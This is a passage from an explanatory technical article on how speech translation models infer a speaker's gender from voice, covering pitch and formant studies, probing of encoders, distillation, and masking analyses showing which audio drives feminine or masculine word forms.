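On average, listeners rated the trans men as slightly more feminine than the trans women. The groups are small and ratings varied widely within them, so this order might not hold in a larger sample. But anyone sorting these trans speakers into men and women by ear would have made many mistakes.

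The ratings also depended on the listener. Trans and non-binary listeners gave the cisgender women an average of 26, compared with 42 from cisgender listeners. Such differences matter if developers use listeners' judgments as training data.

Rosi and McGettigan found several studies in which voice training raised trans women's pitch and formants and made their voices sound more feminine to listeners. Whether a trans woman sounds like other women may therefore depend on whether she has had training.

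### Non-binary speakers before and after training

There is no typical non-binary voice. Chadwick, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes of Gender-Affirming Voice and Communication Modification Training for Non-binary Individuals*, measured the voices of four non-binary people before and after training. Before training, their average pitch in conversation ranged from 112 to 211 hertz. One person's pitch was close to the average for men, and another's was above the average for women.

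All four speakers first aimed for a gender-neutral voice, but two later wanted a somewhat feminine one. Three worked on raising their pitch and one on lowering it. In conversation, two of the three raised their pitch, from 141 to 195 hertz and from 112 to 164, and the one who wanted a lower voice went from 211 to 177. The person who reached 195 hertz, slightly above the cisgender women's average in the study by Hodges-Simeon and colleagues, still described their voice as "somewhat male".

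Four people are too few to show how well such training usually works, but their starting pitches show that a neutral pitch is a poor test for non-binary identity. None of them began near the middle of the 145–175 hertz range that Martinho, Dias and Constantini call neutral.

### One speaker, many voices

All these comparisons treat a person's voice as more or less fixed. Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024), in *Speech After Gender*, tested that assumption with three trans-feminine voice teachers, who help other people change how they sound. The teachers read six sentences at low, medium and high settings of pitch, resonance and weight, which makes 27 combinations. Resonance depends on the shape of the vocal tract, and weight is a buzzy or rumbling quality that depends on how much of the vocal folds vibrates. One teacher left out two combinations to avoid vocal strain, so the resulting Versatile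 Voice Dataset has 79 voices from three people.

The researchers also trained two gender classifiers, which estimate the probability that a speaker is male, on a standard collection of recordings. The classifiers were right 99% and 97% of the time on that collection. On the teachers' recordings, each speaker's probabilities covered almost the entire range from 0 to 1. The average was 0.61 for both classifiers when pitch and resonance were both low, but 0.32 for one and 0.25 for the other when both were high. Resonance had more effect than pitch. Raising resonance alone, with pitch kept low, lowered the averages to 0.51 and 0.38.

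Speaker verification software, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, also performed poorly on the teachers' voices. Netzorg and colleagues tested two systems by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. The rate was around 1% for both systems on ordinary recordings, but 22% for one and 29% for the other on the teachers' voices.

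People also found the task hard. Six non-experts judged whether the recordings in 200 pairs came from the same person and were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The teachers, who had never heard each other's voices before the project, judged recordings of the other two and were right 63% of the time. Non-experts consistently attributed very different voices to different people. The teachers knew how flexible a voice can be, but they did no better than chance on the most dissimilar pairs.

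The two software systems were right about 78% of the time, but that doesn't mean they were better than people. The researchers tested them on all possible pairs of recordings. About two thirds of those pairs came from different speakers, so a program that always answered "different" would have scored about 66%.

Three experts who deliberately changed their voices showed that a classifier with 99% accuracy on standard recordings can give opposite answers about one person's gender on the same day. Their results don't show how often a classifier would misclassify ordinary speakers.

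People may also use clues other than the voice. In *Effects of Linguistic Context and Intonation on Vocal Gender Perception*, Daşdöğen, Abramson and colleagues (2026) asked six listeners and one AI model to judge the gender of four trans women, four cisgender women and four cisgender men. Each speaker's answers were presented both in their original form and as nonsense, with the sounds rearranged. Listeners were more accurate and more confident when the speech made sense, while the model's accuracy was more stable. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and no separate result for the trans women, so it's unclear whether the listeners or the model judged them more accurately.

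### From a population to one person

A voice can support an estimate of how many people who sound like that, in a given population, are women. For a population with equal numbers of men and women, the estimate is:

*P*(woman | pitch) = *f*(pitch | women) / [*f*(pitch | women) + *f*(pitch | men)]

Here *f* is how common that pitch is within each group. With bell curves based on the cisgender readers in the study by Hodges-Simeon and colleagues, a speaker at 145 hertz is equally likely to be a man or a woman. A speaker at 120 hertz is about 99% likely to be a man, and a speaker at 165 hertz is about 99% likely to be a woman.

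These figures hold only for people like those readers. A woman with severe Reinke's oedema who speaks at 120 hertz is given the same 99% probability of being a man, as is a trans woman who speaks at that pitch. Among the clients of a voice clinic for trans women, most people who speak at 120 hertz would be women. A translation system cannot determine from the audio which population a speaker comes from, and measuring the pitch more accurately would not help.

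One of the four people in the non-binary training programme, who uses "she" and is neither a woman nor a man, read a passage aloud at her final assessment with an average pitch of 165 hertz. When she talked about an upsetting subject at the same assessment, after a difficult week, her average was 118 hertz. The formula gives a 99% probability that she is a woman based on her reading and a 99% probability that she is a man based on her talking.

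## Which translation models retain the speaker's voice

Direct systems differ in how much information about the speaker's voice their encoders keep. Researchers check this with probes, such as the classifier that Fucci and colleagues trained to predict "he" or "she" from a model's internal vectors. The translation model doesn't change while the probe trains. If the probe does well on new speakers, the vectors must contain information about the voice that separates the two groups.

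### How the probe works

An encoder produces more vectors for a longer recording, but a simple classifier needs a fixed-size input. Earlier studies often averaged the vectors or kept only the largest value in each dimension. Fucci and colleagues suspected that this could hide information that appears in only part of a recording, so they designed a probe that learns which parts to weight most heavily.

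Call the encoder's vectors *x*₁ to *x*_L. The probe multiplies each vector by two matrices that it learns, which gives a key *k* and a value *v*. It also learns a single query vector *q*, the same for every recording. It then computes a weight for each position and a weighted sum of the values:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

*o* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

Here *d* is the number of dimensions in each vector. A position gets a high weight if its key matches the query, and the weights add up to 1. A final layer turns *o* into a probability for "he" and one for "she". Decoders use the same kind of attention on the encoder's vectors, so the probe roughly indicates what gender information a decoder could get from them.

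Fucci and colleagues score the probe by its macro F1. For each gender:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For each gender, *P* (precision) is the share of the probe's guesses of that gender that are right, and *R* (recall) is the share of that gender's recordings that the probe identifies correctly. Macro F1 is the average of the two genders' F1 scores. On a balanced test, random guessing scores about 50, and answering "she" every time scores 33.

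Scores depend heavily on the choice of probe. On one model's vectors, a probe that kept the largest values scored 54.5, one that averaged the values scored 76.4, and the attention-based probe scored 89.6. A low score can therefore mean that the probe was too weak to detect information the vectors did contain.

### Three models compared

Fucci and colleagues tested three models that translate English into Spanish, French and Italian. One is a conventional encoder-decoder model trained on the recorded talks in MuST-C. The other two, Meta's SeamlessM4T and a research model called ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model. An adapter between the two parts shortens the sequence of speech vectors and maps it into a form the text model can process. The researchers probed these two models before and after the adapter.

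They trained the probes on 5,061 clips from 1,417 speakers and tested them on other speakers, using the MuST-SHE recordings whose words don't reveal the speaker's gender. The table gives averages over the three languages. COMET is a trained model that scores overall translation quality.

| | Encoder-decoder | ZeroSwot | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score before adapter | no adapter | 89.6 | 68.5 |
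| Probe score on final speech vectors | 94.6 | 61.4 | 54.0 |
| Gender accuracy, all words (%) | 85.6 | 62.8 | 53.4 |
| Gender accuracy, feminine (%) | 78.5 | 50.7 | 14.3 |
| Gender accuracy, masculine (%) | 92.3 | 74.9 | 90.3 |
| COMET | 74.8 | 83.9 | 80.4 |

The article's text mistakenly gives the encoder-decoder model's masculine accuracy as 87.62%. The figures for the three languages in the results table average 92.25%.

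The encoder-decoder model has the lowest translation quality of the three but is by far the best at using feminine forms for female speakers. The adapters in the other two models remove much of the information about the speaker's gender, although SeamlessM4T has already lost a good deal of it before the adapter.

Feminine accuracy depends on how strong the masculine default is and how well the model tells male and female speakers apart. To isolate the second factor, one can subtract the share of men's words translated as feminine from the share of women's words translated as feminine. The difference is 71 percentage points for the encoder-decoder model (78.5 minus 7.7), 26 for ZeroSwot and 5 for SeamlessM4T.

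A system without access to the voice can also show a small difference between male and female speakers, because the men and women in the talks say slightly different things. The text translator that Gaido and colleagues tested on the same kind of sentence showed a difference of 5 points in Italian and 6 in French. SeamlessM4T takes audio as input but distinguished men from women no better than a translator working from a transcript.

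In this comparison, the model with the least gender information used masculine forms for nearly every speaker. This conflicts with an assumption that Fucci and colleagues point out is common among researchers, that removing gender information from a language system makes it fairer.

### Does the decoder use what the probe finds?

Fucci and colleagues report that gender accuracy rises almost linearly with probe scores, with an R² of 0.99. R² is the share of the variation in gender accuracy that a straight-line fit to the probe scores accounts for. The figures in their tables give 0.98, which looks just as strong at first sight.

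But the line is fitted to nine points from three models. Each model contributes one point per language, and its three points lie close together, so the line mostly connects three clusters. Counting each model once gives an equally close fit, but a fit that close would arise by chance about 7% of the time, compared with the less than 1% that the researchers report. Within a single model, the relationship mostly disappears. For both SeamlessM4T and the encoder-decoder model, Spanish has the lowest probe score of the three languages but the highest gender accuracy.

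The models also differ in their training data, size and design, and any of these could affect both numbers. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational but still conclude that the models likely use the voice. That conclusion is reasonable for the encoder-decoder model, because its 71-point difference between men and women would be hard to explain if it didn't use the voice. Conti and colleagues later produced causal evidence for the same model by masking parts of the audio.

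High probe scores don't guarantee correct translations. In 33 to 38 cases per language, the probe correctly identified a woman from the encoder-decoder model's vectors, but the model still used a masculine form. The opposite error, a feminine form for a correctly identified man, occurred two to four times per language.

Some of the errors in translating women's speech follow occupational stereotypes. One woman says that people formed her "as a democratic citizen and a bridge builder". The model translated "citizen" as the feminine "ciudadana" but "builder" as the masculine "constructor". It evidently had information about her voice when it produced the first word, and the second came from the same recording.

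### Why a better translator can be worse with gender

SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot translate better largely because they build on No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a text translation model from Meta, and text translation models learn from far more data. Building on a text model is also a plausible reason for their trouble with gender.

ZeroSwot's training shows how an adapter can discard the voice. The NLLB model stays fixed, and the speech component learns to produce vectors as close as possible to those that NLLB computes for the transcript. If a man and a woman both say "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the two recordings have the same target. Any difference between the speakers that remains in the vectors moves them away from that target, so the training penalises the model for keeping the voice. The match is imperfect in practice, which may be why ZeroSwot still distinguishes speakers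 to some extent.

Another cause is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). When the teacher is a text translator, the student minimises this quantity at each step:

loss = −Σ *p*_teacher(*w* | words so far, transcript) × log *p*_student(*w* | words so far, audio)

The sum covers every possible next token *w*. Suppose that after "Sono" the teacher gives "nato" a probability of 85% and "nata" 15%. As in a cascade, these probabilities are the same for every speaker. The student's loss is lowest when it gives everyone the same probabilities as the teacher, and rises if its probabilities vary with the voice. When the student picks the more likely word, it uses the masculine "nato" for every woman. SeamlessM4T's training included distillation from text translation.

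Gaido and colleagues measured gender accuracy at successive stages of such training. Their direct system first learned from machine translations of transcripts, which is close to how Google made the training data for Meet. It then learned from recorded speech with human translations. The teacher guided both stages. Finally, the system trained on the human translations without the teacher.

| | Women's words in the feminine (%) | Men's words in the feminine (%) | Difference (points) |
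|---|---|---|---|
| Italian: text teacher | 16.2 | 11.5 | 5 |
| Italian: after distillation | 20.9 | 15.1 | 6 |
| Italian: after further training | 33.6 | 19.6 | 14 |
| French: text teacher | 16.2 | 10.4 | 6 |
| French: after distillation | 26.9 | 20.6 | 6 |
| French: after further training | 32.3 | 20.5 | 12 |

In French, distillation weakened the masculine default but made the student no better than the teacher at distinguishing women from men. Feminine forms for women rose from 16.2% with the teacher to 26.9% with the student, but they also rose for men. Only the final stage, which used human translations that matched each speaker's gender, clearly widened the difference between women and men.

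Gaido and colleagues conclude that distillation improves overall quality but harms gender translation. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of distillation, because they trained no system without a teacher from the start, and the last stage both removed the teacher and added training. That stage also raised the Italian BLEU score from 23.6 to 27.5, so quality and gender accuracy improved together. The direct system that Bentivogli and colleagues built in 2020 offers some support for the conclusion. It translated less well, but its difference between women and men in Italian was about 37 points.

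Adapters and distillation from text can't be the whole explanation. Conti and colleagues compared the encoder-decoder model that Fucci and colleagues tested with models that use a different encoder, called a Conformer. The Conformer models were also trained only on MuST-C and had no adapter to a text model, yet their feminine accuracy was between 39% and 50%, compared with 77% to 81% for the other model. Each Conformer model translates into one language, while the other model handles several. Learning several languages that mark the speaker's gender might make the voice more useful in training, but that is a guess, and the difference in encoders could also explain the gap. Fucci and colleagues didn't probe the Conformer models, so it's unclear whether their encoders lose the voice or their decoders fail to use it.

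### What speech LLMs keep

Speech LLMs also connect a speech encoder to a text model through an adapter, often called a projector, but at least some of them keep the voice that ZeroSwot loses. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba. Their probe identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the 13th layer of the encoder onward, and the projector didn't remove this information.

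Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found much the same for speaking style in *Heard but Not Heeded*, using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy or whispered. Probes identified the style about 82% to 84% of the time from the late encoder layers of Qwen2-Audio and its successor Qwen2.5-Omni, and 78% to 81% of the time after the projector, compared with 14% for guessing. Qwen2-Audio's projector is a single linear layer that expands each vector from 1,280 numbers to 4,096, which can rearrange information without discarding any. Training an adapter to imitate text vectors, by contrast, encourages it to discard information about how the speaker sounds.

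A model can keep information about the voice and still fail to use it. When Koduru and colleagues asked the models to describe the tone of a recording, Qwen2-Audio was right only 20% of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 54%. They attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training, which included generating speech.

Banerjee and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio with conflicting voice and text, for example by pairing a woman's recording with a transcript that said the speaker was male. They estimated that text influenced the model's answers about 18 times as much as audio did. When they blocked the pathway that carried the false claim into the model's free-form answers, the share of answers that followed the claim fell from 100% to 38%. The model could evidently use the audio once the text stopped interfering. Ordinary sentences for translation contain no false claim about the speaker, so we can't predict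 from these figures how often the model would write the masculine "nato" for a woman.

Speech LLMs also differ in how well they identify a speaker's gender. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), researchers asked three of them for the perceived gender of the speakers in 180 recordings, half by men and half by women. Qwen3-Omni was right 98% of the time, OmniVinci 78%, and LFM2-Audio 50%, the same as guessing. Even models that can identify gender from a voice may rely on other evidence. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found that five speech models often judged a speaker's gender by the topic.

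One possible reason is that many speech LLMs work like cascades internally. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech LLMs with cascades built on the same language models. He found a literal transcript when he decoded the speech LLMs' hidden states into words, and the models depended on this text to do their tasks. He concludes that in most deployed uses, current speech LLMs are "expensive cascades". If a model translates mainly from its internal transcript, it will tend towards the same masculine default as a cascade, even if a probe can find the speaker's gender elsewhere in its states.

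### Which gender bias each test measures

*Hearing to Translate*, the broadest comparison of speech LLMs as translators, includes two tests of gender bias. Neither measures which gender a model gives to words that refer to the speaker, so a model can do well on both and still get the speaker's gender wrong.

In the first test, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) compared overall translation quality for male and female speakers who read sentences aloud from a benchmark called FLEURS:

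gap = 100 × (quality for men − quality for women) / quality for men

A positive gap means that men get better translations. Apart from OWSM, a speech model that did much worse for women, all the systems had gaps between −2.4 and 0.9. Qwen3-Omni's was −0.5 when translating from English. The gap for the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash was also small, at −1.8. This test can reveal, for example, that a system misunderstands women more often than men. But the speakers are reading other people's sentences, and the quality metric works from text, so it cannot penalise a masculine form that is wrong for the speaker.

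The second test, WinoST, uses spoken sentences about people in various occupations, with pronouns that reveal their gender. For "The developer finished early because she was tired", the translation should refer to the developer as a woman, whoever reads the sentence aloud. The gap here uses the same formula to compare accuracy for male and female characters. It was 12 for Qwen3-Omni, 9 for Voxtral (another speech LLM), 48 for Qwen2-Audio and 66 for Phi-4-Multimodal.

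In cascades, the gap depended almost entirely on the language model that translated the transcript. It was 25 to 27 with Gemma 3, 18 to 19 with Aya, and −3 to −4 with Tower+, whichever speech recogniser was used. Papi and colleagues therefore trace this bias mainly to the text-generating part of the system. Cascades with Tower+ had the smallest gaps of all, even though they translate "I was born" without access to the voice.

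| Test | What it compares | What determines the correct gender | Can a cascade do well without knowing the speaker's gender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS gap | Overall quality for male and female speakers | Not tested | Yes |
| WinoST gap | Accuracy for male and female characters | Pronouns in the sentence | Yes |
| MuST-SHE, Category 1 | Words about the speaker | The speaker's stated pronouns | No |

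SeamlessM4T's results differed widely between two benchmarks. On FLEURS, its quality gap when translating from English was −1.3, slightly in women's favour. On MuST-SHE, the version that Fucci and colleagues tested gave women the masculine form for about 86% of the covered words.

Conti and colleagues left speech LLMs to future work, and Papi and colleagues didn't score words about the speaker. Qwen3-Omni translates about as well as the best cascades and nearly always identifies a speaker's gender when asked. These results don't show whether it gives a woman "nata" or "nato", but a developer could test this by running the model on MuST-SHE.

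## How the voice changes the translated word

A probe can show that a model's internal vectors contain information about the speaker's gender, but not whether the model uses it to choose a word. Conti and colleagues, who presented their study at the LREC conference in May 2026, tested this by removing information from a model and checking whether the gender of a translated word changed. In one example, the model translated the English word "become" into Italian as the feminine "diventata" instead of the masculine "diventato".

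Fucci and colleagues compared this same encoder-decoder model with SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot. Conti and colleagues call it the Transformer, after its network type, and compare it with the Conformer models, which get women's forms right much less often.

### One word, three estimates

To measure how strongly a model favours one form over the other, Conti and colleagues use a ratio:

preference for the feminine = *p*(diventata) / [*p*(diventata) + *p*(diventato)]

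The ratio ignores everything else the model could have written. If the model gave "diventata" a probability of 60% and "diventato" 20%, and spread the other 20% over other words, the ratio would be 0.75. The same formula gives a word's usual gender in the training data, with the number of occurrences in place of the probabilities. For "become", the results were:

| | Masculine "diventato" | Feminine "diventata" |
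|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the training data | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Decoder without the audio | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Full model with the audio | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Without the audio, the odds were about six to one for the masculine. With it, they were about 99 to one for the feminine.

The audio contains the English words as well as the voice, so this jump doesn't prove that the voice caused it. But in this part of MuST-SHE, the words alone contain little information about the speaker's gender. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* probed text-only models on such sentences and could not recover the speaker's gender accurately.

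### Does the model copy its training data?

A common explanation of gender bias is that models repeat what is most frequent in their training data. If the Transformer had simply chosen the most frequent form of each word, it would have written "diventato".

Conti and colleagues checked every gendered word about the speaker that the Transformer produced. About 90% of these words are more common in the masculine in the training data, so a model that always used the more common form would have made about 90% of them masculine. The Transformer made only 55% to 57% of them masculine, depending on the language. Of the words it made feminine, 86% to 92% are more common in the masculine in the training data.

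The frequency of individual words may still have had a small influence. Across the three languages, the model chose the feminine form for 42% of the words that are more often masculine in the training data and 53% of those that are more often feminine. But only 109 words are more often feminine, and women may use those words more.

If masculine forms appear more often than feminine ones in the training data, the decoder may also learn to favour the masculine in general, even for a word like "diventato" that is only slightly more common than its feminine form.

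### What the decoder would write without the audio

A decoder's internal language model is what it would predict from the words it has already produced, without the audio. In principle, one could calculate this by averaging over every possible recording:

*p*(next token | tokens so far) = Σ *p*(next token | tokens so far, audio) × *p*(audio | tokens so far)

The sum covers all possible audio, so nobody can compute it. Researchers approximate it by removing the audio from the model. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020) applied this method to speech recognition in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They wanted to subtract what a recogniser had learned about the wording of its training data, so that the recogniser would adapt better to other subjects.

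Conti and colleagues do this by replacing every vector from the encoder with zeros. The decoder still receives the Italian words produced so far and assigns probabilities to "diventata" and "diventato" as usual. According to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), a vector of zeros is a reasonable stand-in for average audio because encoders usually end with a step that centres their output on zero.

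Using zeros gives only a rough estimate of a model's internal language model. In *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*, Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of making this estimate for a speech recogniser and scored each by perplexity, which is lower the better the estimate predicts real text. On telephone conversations, zeros had a perplexity of 114 and the best method had 26. The methods differed less in how much they improved recognition, with word error rates of 13.5% for zeros and 13.0% for the best method. Conti and colleagues cite this study as showing that zeros perform on par with more complex methods, but Zeineldeen and colleagues conclude that zeros are not the best choice.

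The figure of 0.85 for "diventato" could therefore be quite inaccurate. The direction is more certain, because it matches the masculine skew of the training data and the masculine default of text translators. The table shows the Transformer's results for all the words Conti and colleagues studied. The last two rows are calculated from their counts.

| | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
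| Average masculine share in the training data | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average masculine preference without the audio | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| – for words the full model made feminine | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| – for words the full model made masculine | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Feminine words that were less likely than the masculine without the audio | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| Masculine words that were less likely than the feminine without the audio | 7% | 4% | 5% |

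The decoder is more biased toward masculine words than its training data is. Most of the feminine words appeared only because the audio reversed this bias, while nearly all the masculine words were already the more likely choice without the audio.

Without the audio, the preference for masculine forms is weaker for words that the full model made feminine. The voice can't have directly caused this difference, which probably comes from the earlier Italian words. The full model produced those words with the audio, and a feminine "nata" makes "cresciuta" likely even without it.

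Without the audio, the Conformer models have a weaker masculine preference than the Transformer, about 0.64 on average, but they give women the masculine more often because the audio changes that preference less. The correlation between the preferences with and without the audio was 0.62 to 0.65 for the Conformers and 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer. Based on the squared correlations, the internal language model accounts for about 40% of the variation in the full model's preferences for the Conformers and 14% to 22% for the Transformer. How often a system misgenders women therefore depends on both the strength of the decoder's preference and how much the audio can change it.

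Developers can also use the internal language model to steer a system towards the gendered form a speaker wants, as *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) did.

### Tracing "diventata" back to the audio

Researchers can find out which parts of a recording led a model to choose a feminine form by hiding some of the audio and checking whether the word's gender changes in the translation. *The Unheard Alternative* introduced a method for this, building on a more general technique that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues described in *SPES* (2024).

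A program first divides the spectrogram into small segments by grouping neighbouring points with similar energy, so the segments tend to follow patterns in the sound, such as formants. It does this at three levels of detail, with up to 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 segments.

The program then masks about half of the segments at random, which means replacing them with the average energy of the recording. It gives the model the damaged spectrogram, along with the Italian words that precede "diventata", and records the new probabilities of "diventata" and "diventato". It does this 20,000 times with different random masks, and scores each run by how far the preference ratio fell:

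relative score = *p*(*t*) / [*p*(*t*) + *p*(*f*)] − *p̃*(*t*) / [*p̃*(*t*) + *p̃*(*f*)]

*t* is the target, the form that the model originally produced, and *f* is the foil, the same word in the other gender. *p̃* marks the probabilities with the mask. A segment's final score is its average over all the runs that masked it. Hiding a high-scoring segment tends to push the model from "diventata" towards "diventato". Together, the scores form a heat map of the recording.

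Models often split words into pieces, so the program also has to calculate the probability of the whole word. For the woman who called herself "the classic Asian student", the Transformer produced the feminine "studentessa" as "studente" plus "ssa". Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces gives 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for the masculine "studente". The masculine figure is too high because "studente" is also the beginning of "studentessa", and the model nearly always continued it with "ssa". The method therefore also multiplies by the probability that a new word starts after the last piece, which lowers the masculine to 0.004. Without this step, the program would have given the wrong form the higher probability in fewer than ten cases.

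### Why a simple difference fails

Earlier research on text models used a different score, which subtracts the foil's change in probability from the target's:

difference score = [*p*(*t*) − *p̃*(*t*)] − [*p*(*f*) − *p̃*(*f*)]

This works badly when one form is much more likely than the other. In an invented example, the model gives "diventata" a probability of 0.900 and "diventato" 0.009. Mask A hides part of the word "become", which makes the model's choice of verb less certain but not its choice of gender. Mask B hides some of the evidence about the speaker's gender.

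| | *p*(diventata) | *p*(diventato) | Preference for the feminine | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.900 | 0.009 | 0.990 | – | – |
| Mask A | 0.300 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.594 | 0.000 |
| Mask B | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.778 | 0.391 | 0.212 |

The difference score is higher for mask A, which had no effect on gender. The probability of "diventato" was already so small that its fall barely affects the score, which mostly reflects the drop in "diventata". The relative score is zero for mask A because both forms became less likely in the same proportion.

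*The Unheard Alternative* found the same problem in real recordings. For the Transformer's French translations, heat maps based on the difference score were almost the same as maps made without the foil, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.33 for the relative score.

The researchers then masked the highest-scoring parts of each recording and translated it again. With the difference score, fewer than 20% of the words still appeared in either gender after the researchers masked 2% of the spectrogram. With the relative score, more than 30% still appeared after they masked 20% of the spectrogram. The difference score had found the audio that the model needed to translate the word at all, while the relative score found audio that had more to do with the word's gender.

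### How often masking changes the gender

A heat map is only a set of scores, so Conti and colleagues tested each one by masking the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of the spectrogram. Masking 2% was enough to change the translation of "become" from "diventata" to "diventato". Across all the words, the gender changed in 41% of cases in Spanish, 47% in French and 37% in Italian. The Conformers' results were similar, at 41% to 45%.

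Feminine words changed much more often than masculine ones, especially in the Transformer:

| | Feminine words that changed (%) | Masculine words that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Spanish | 60.8 | 19.2 |
| Transformer, French | 66.7 | 24.9 |
| Transformer, Italian | 52.2 | 21.1 |
| Conformer, Spanish | 47.5 | 33.6 |
| Conformer, French | 51.0 | 37.6 |
| Conformer, Italian | 44.7 | 41.3 |

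Conti and colleagues conclude that the Transformer needs evidence from the audio to produce a feminine form, but can produce a masculine one from its internal language model alone. Hiding part of a man's voice often makes no difference because the decoder would have produced the masculine form anyway.

A more sceptical explanation is that any serious damage to the audio, wherever it occurs, makes the model return to its masculine default. This could account for some of the changes from feminine to masculine, but it doesn't explain well why 19% to 25% of masculine words became feminine, since those changes went against the default.

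Cases where the gender stayed the same are hard to interpret, because the model may have relied on earlier Italian words or stopped producing the word in either form. The findings about pitch, formants and the word "I" come from the cases where the gender did change.

### Formants, pitch and a complication

To test whether translation models identify a speaker's gender by pitch, as researchers had generally assumed, Conti and colleagues averaged the heat maps at each frequency. The highest scores were in the formant region, above 350 hertz, rather than in the pitch region below it. The scores peaked at about 500–900 and 1,200–1,600 hertz for masculine words, and at about 800–1,100 and 1,400–1,800 hertz for feminine words. These ranges roughly match the first two formants of men's and women's vowels.

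Pitch may still contribute. In 99.9% of the Transformer's changed cases, the masked area included at least one point in the pitch region, but this is weak evidence. If the model's 80 frequency bands have the usual spacing, about ten of them are there, and a mask that spreads across most frequencies will almost always touch one.

The shift in the peaks between men and women is also weaker evidence than it looks that the formant region affects gender. Women's formants are higher, so the peaks would shift in any task that involved recognising vowels. When Fucci and colleagues used their original technique to explain how a model transcribed the word "so", which doesn't require knowing the speaker's gender, the important frequencies were slightly higher for women than for men. The evidence that the formant region affects gender comes from the relative score and the masking test.

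Labelling the two regions "pitch" and "formants" is also a simplification, because the formant region contains information about pitch too. Vocal folds vibrating at 200 hertz also produce sound at 400, 600, 800 hertz and so on, and the spacing of these higher components depends on the pitch. The heat maps show that the model uses a wide range of frequencies and that the lowest ones are not the most important, but they can't completely separate the effect of formants from that of pitch. A cleaner test would shift one and leave the other unchanged, as Hillenbrand and Clark did with human listeners.

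### How "I" comes to work like "he" or "she"

The heat maps also show where in the sentence the important audio occurs. Conti and colleagues used software to match each English word to its place in the recording, and found the word with the highest score. In the Transformer's changed cases, that word was "I" 38% of the time for Spanish, 36% for French and 46% for Italian. Counting related words such as "I'm", "my" and "myself" as well raised the figures to between 43% and 54%.

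These words are common in sentences about oneself, but that doesn't fully explain the result for "I", which scored highest more often when masking changed the gender than when it didn't. The published percentages imply that "I" scored highest in only about 17% to 26% of the unchanged cases. The true figures for the changed cases may be higher than reported, because other words that often scored highest, such as "was", "when" and "and", tended to be next to "I" in the sentence, and the software doesn't place word boundaries exactly.

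Conti and colleagues compare this to how text translators handle pronouns. To translate "She said she was tired" into Italian, a model has to connect "tired" with "she" to get the feminine "stanca". Linguists call this link coreference because both words concern the same person. In "I was tired", "I" identifies the person but not the gender. In a recording, however, the Transformer can connect "tired" with "I" and take the gender from how the speaker's voice sounds on that word, as if the speaker had said "he" or "she".

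Masking "I" hides a moment of the speaker's voice, but it may also stop the model from recognising that the sentence is about the speaker. The model could then still have plenty of evidence about the voice but fail to apply it to "become". The experiment can't separate these two effects. Some of the formants' importance could also come from the need to recognise the vowel in "I". Both effects fit the idea that the model links the gendered word to the speaker through "I", but they have different implications for how much of the gender information is in that one word.

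If the model does work this way, it could use the voice to choose the gender of words about the speaker but not of words about other people. It could also predictably get the gender wrong in quotations. If a man says, "My mother told me, 'I am tired'", the "I" refers to his mother but is spoken in his voice. A model that relied on the sound of "I" would tend to write the masculine "stanco", unless the word "mother" outweighed it.

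The Conformers depend less on "I". For them, "I" and related words had the highest score in only 15% to 20% of the changed cases, hardly more often than in all cases (12% to 20%), though "I" was still the word that most often scored highest in every language. Sometimes the highest-scoring word was the one whose translation needed a gender, such as "grew", translated as "cresciuta". Conti and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model can learn to use "I", but that the Transformer does so more effectively, which would help explain why it gets more women's forms right.

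### Would changing the pitch hide a speaker's gender?

Someone who doesn't want a translation system to infer gender could alter the recording before the system receives it. Conti and colleagues warn that changing only the pitch would probably not be enough, because information about gender is spread over many frequencies. If a woman's recording were lowered to a typical man's pitch, it would still have her formants, and listeners would usually still hear a woman.

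This is a prediction, because Conti and colleagues masked parts of recordings and did not shift their pitch. Lowering a recording's pitch would also move its higher components in the formant region, so it might affect a model more than the heat maps suggest.

They cite the "pitch manipulation" that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues proposed in *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) as an example of a method that may be insufficient. Despite its name, that method also changes formants. To make a man's voice sound like a woman's, it moves his median pitch to around 250 hertz and raises his formants by 20%. To make a woman's voice sound like a man's, it moves her median pitch to around 140 hertz and lowers her formants by 20%. The warning therefore applies to tools that change only the pitch.

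Fucci and colleagues designed their method to improve speech recognition for women, who are fewer than men in the training data. *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models* (2023) used the method to train a translation system on altered voices, so that the system would not learn to connect a voice with a gendered form.

### How far the findings apply

Conti and colleagues mainly studied two kinds of model that are no longer among the best translators. They chose these models because both were trained only on MuST-C, so they could compare the models' translations with the training data. Companies rarely publish the training data for newer systems. The researchers also wanted a model that gets gender right often enough for them to study how it does so.

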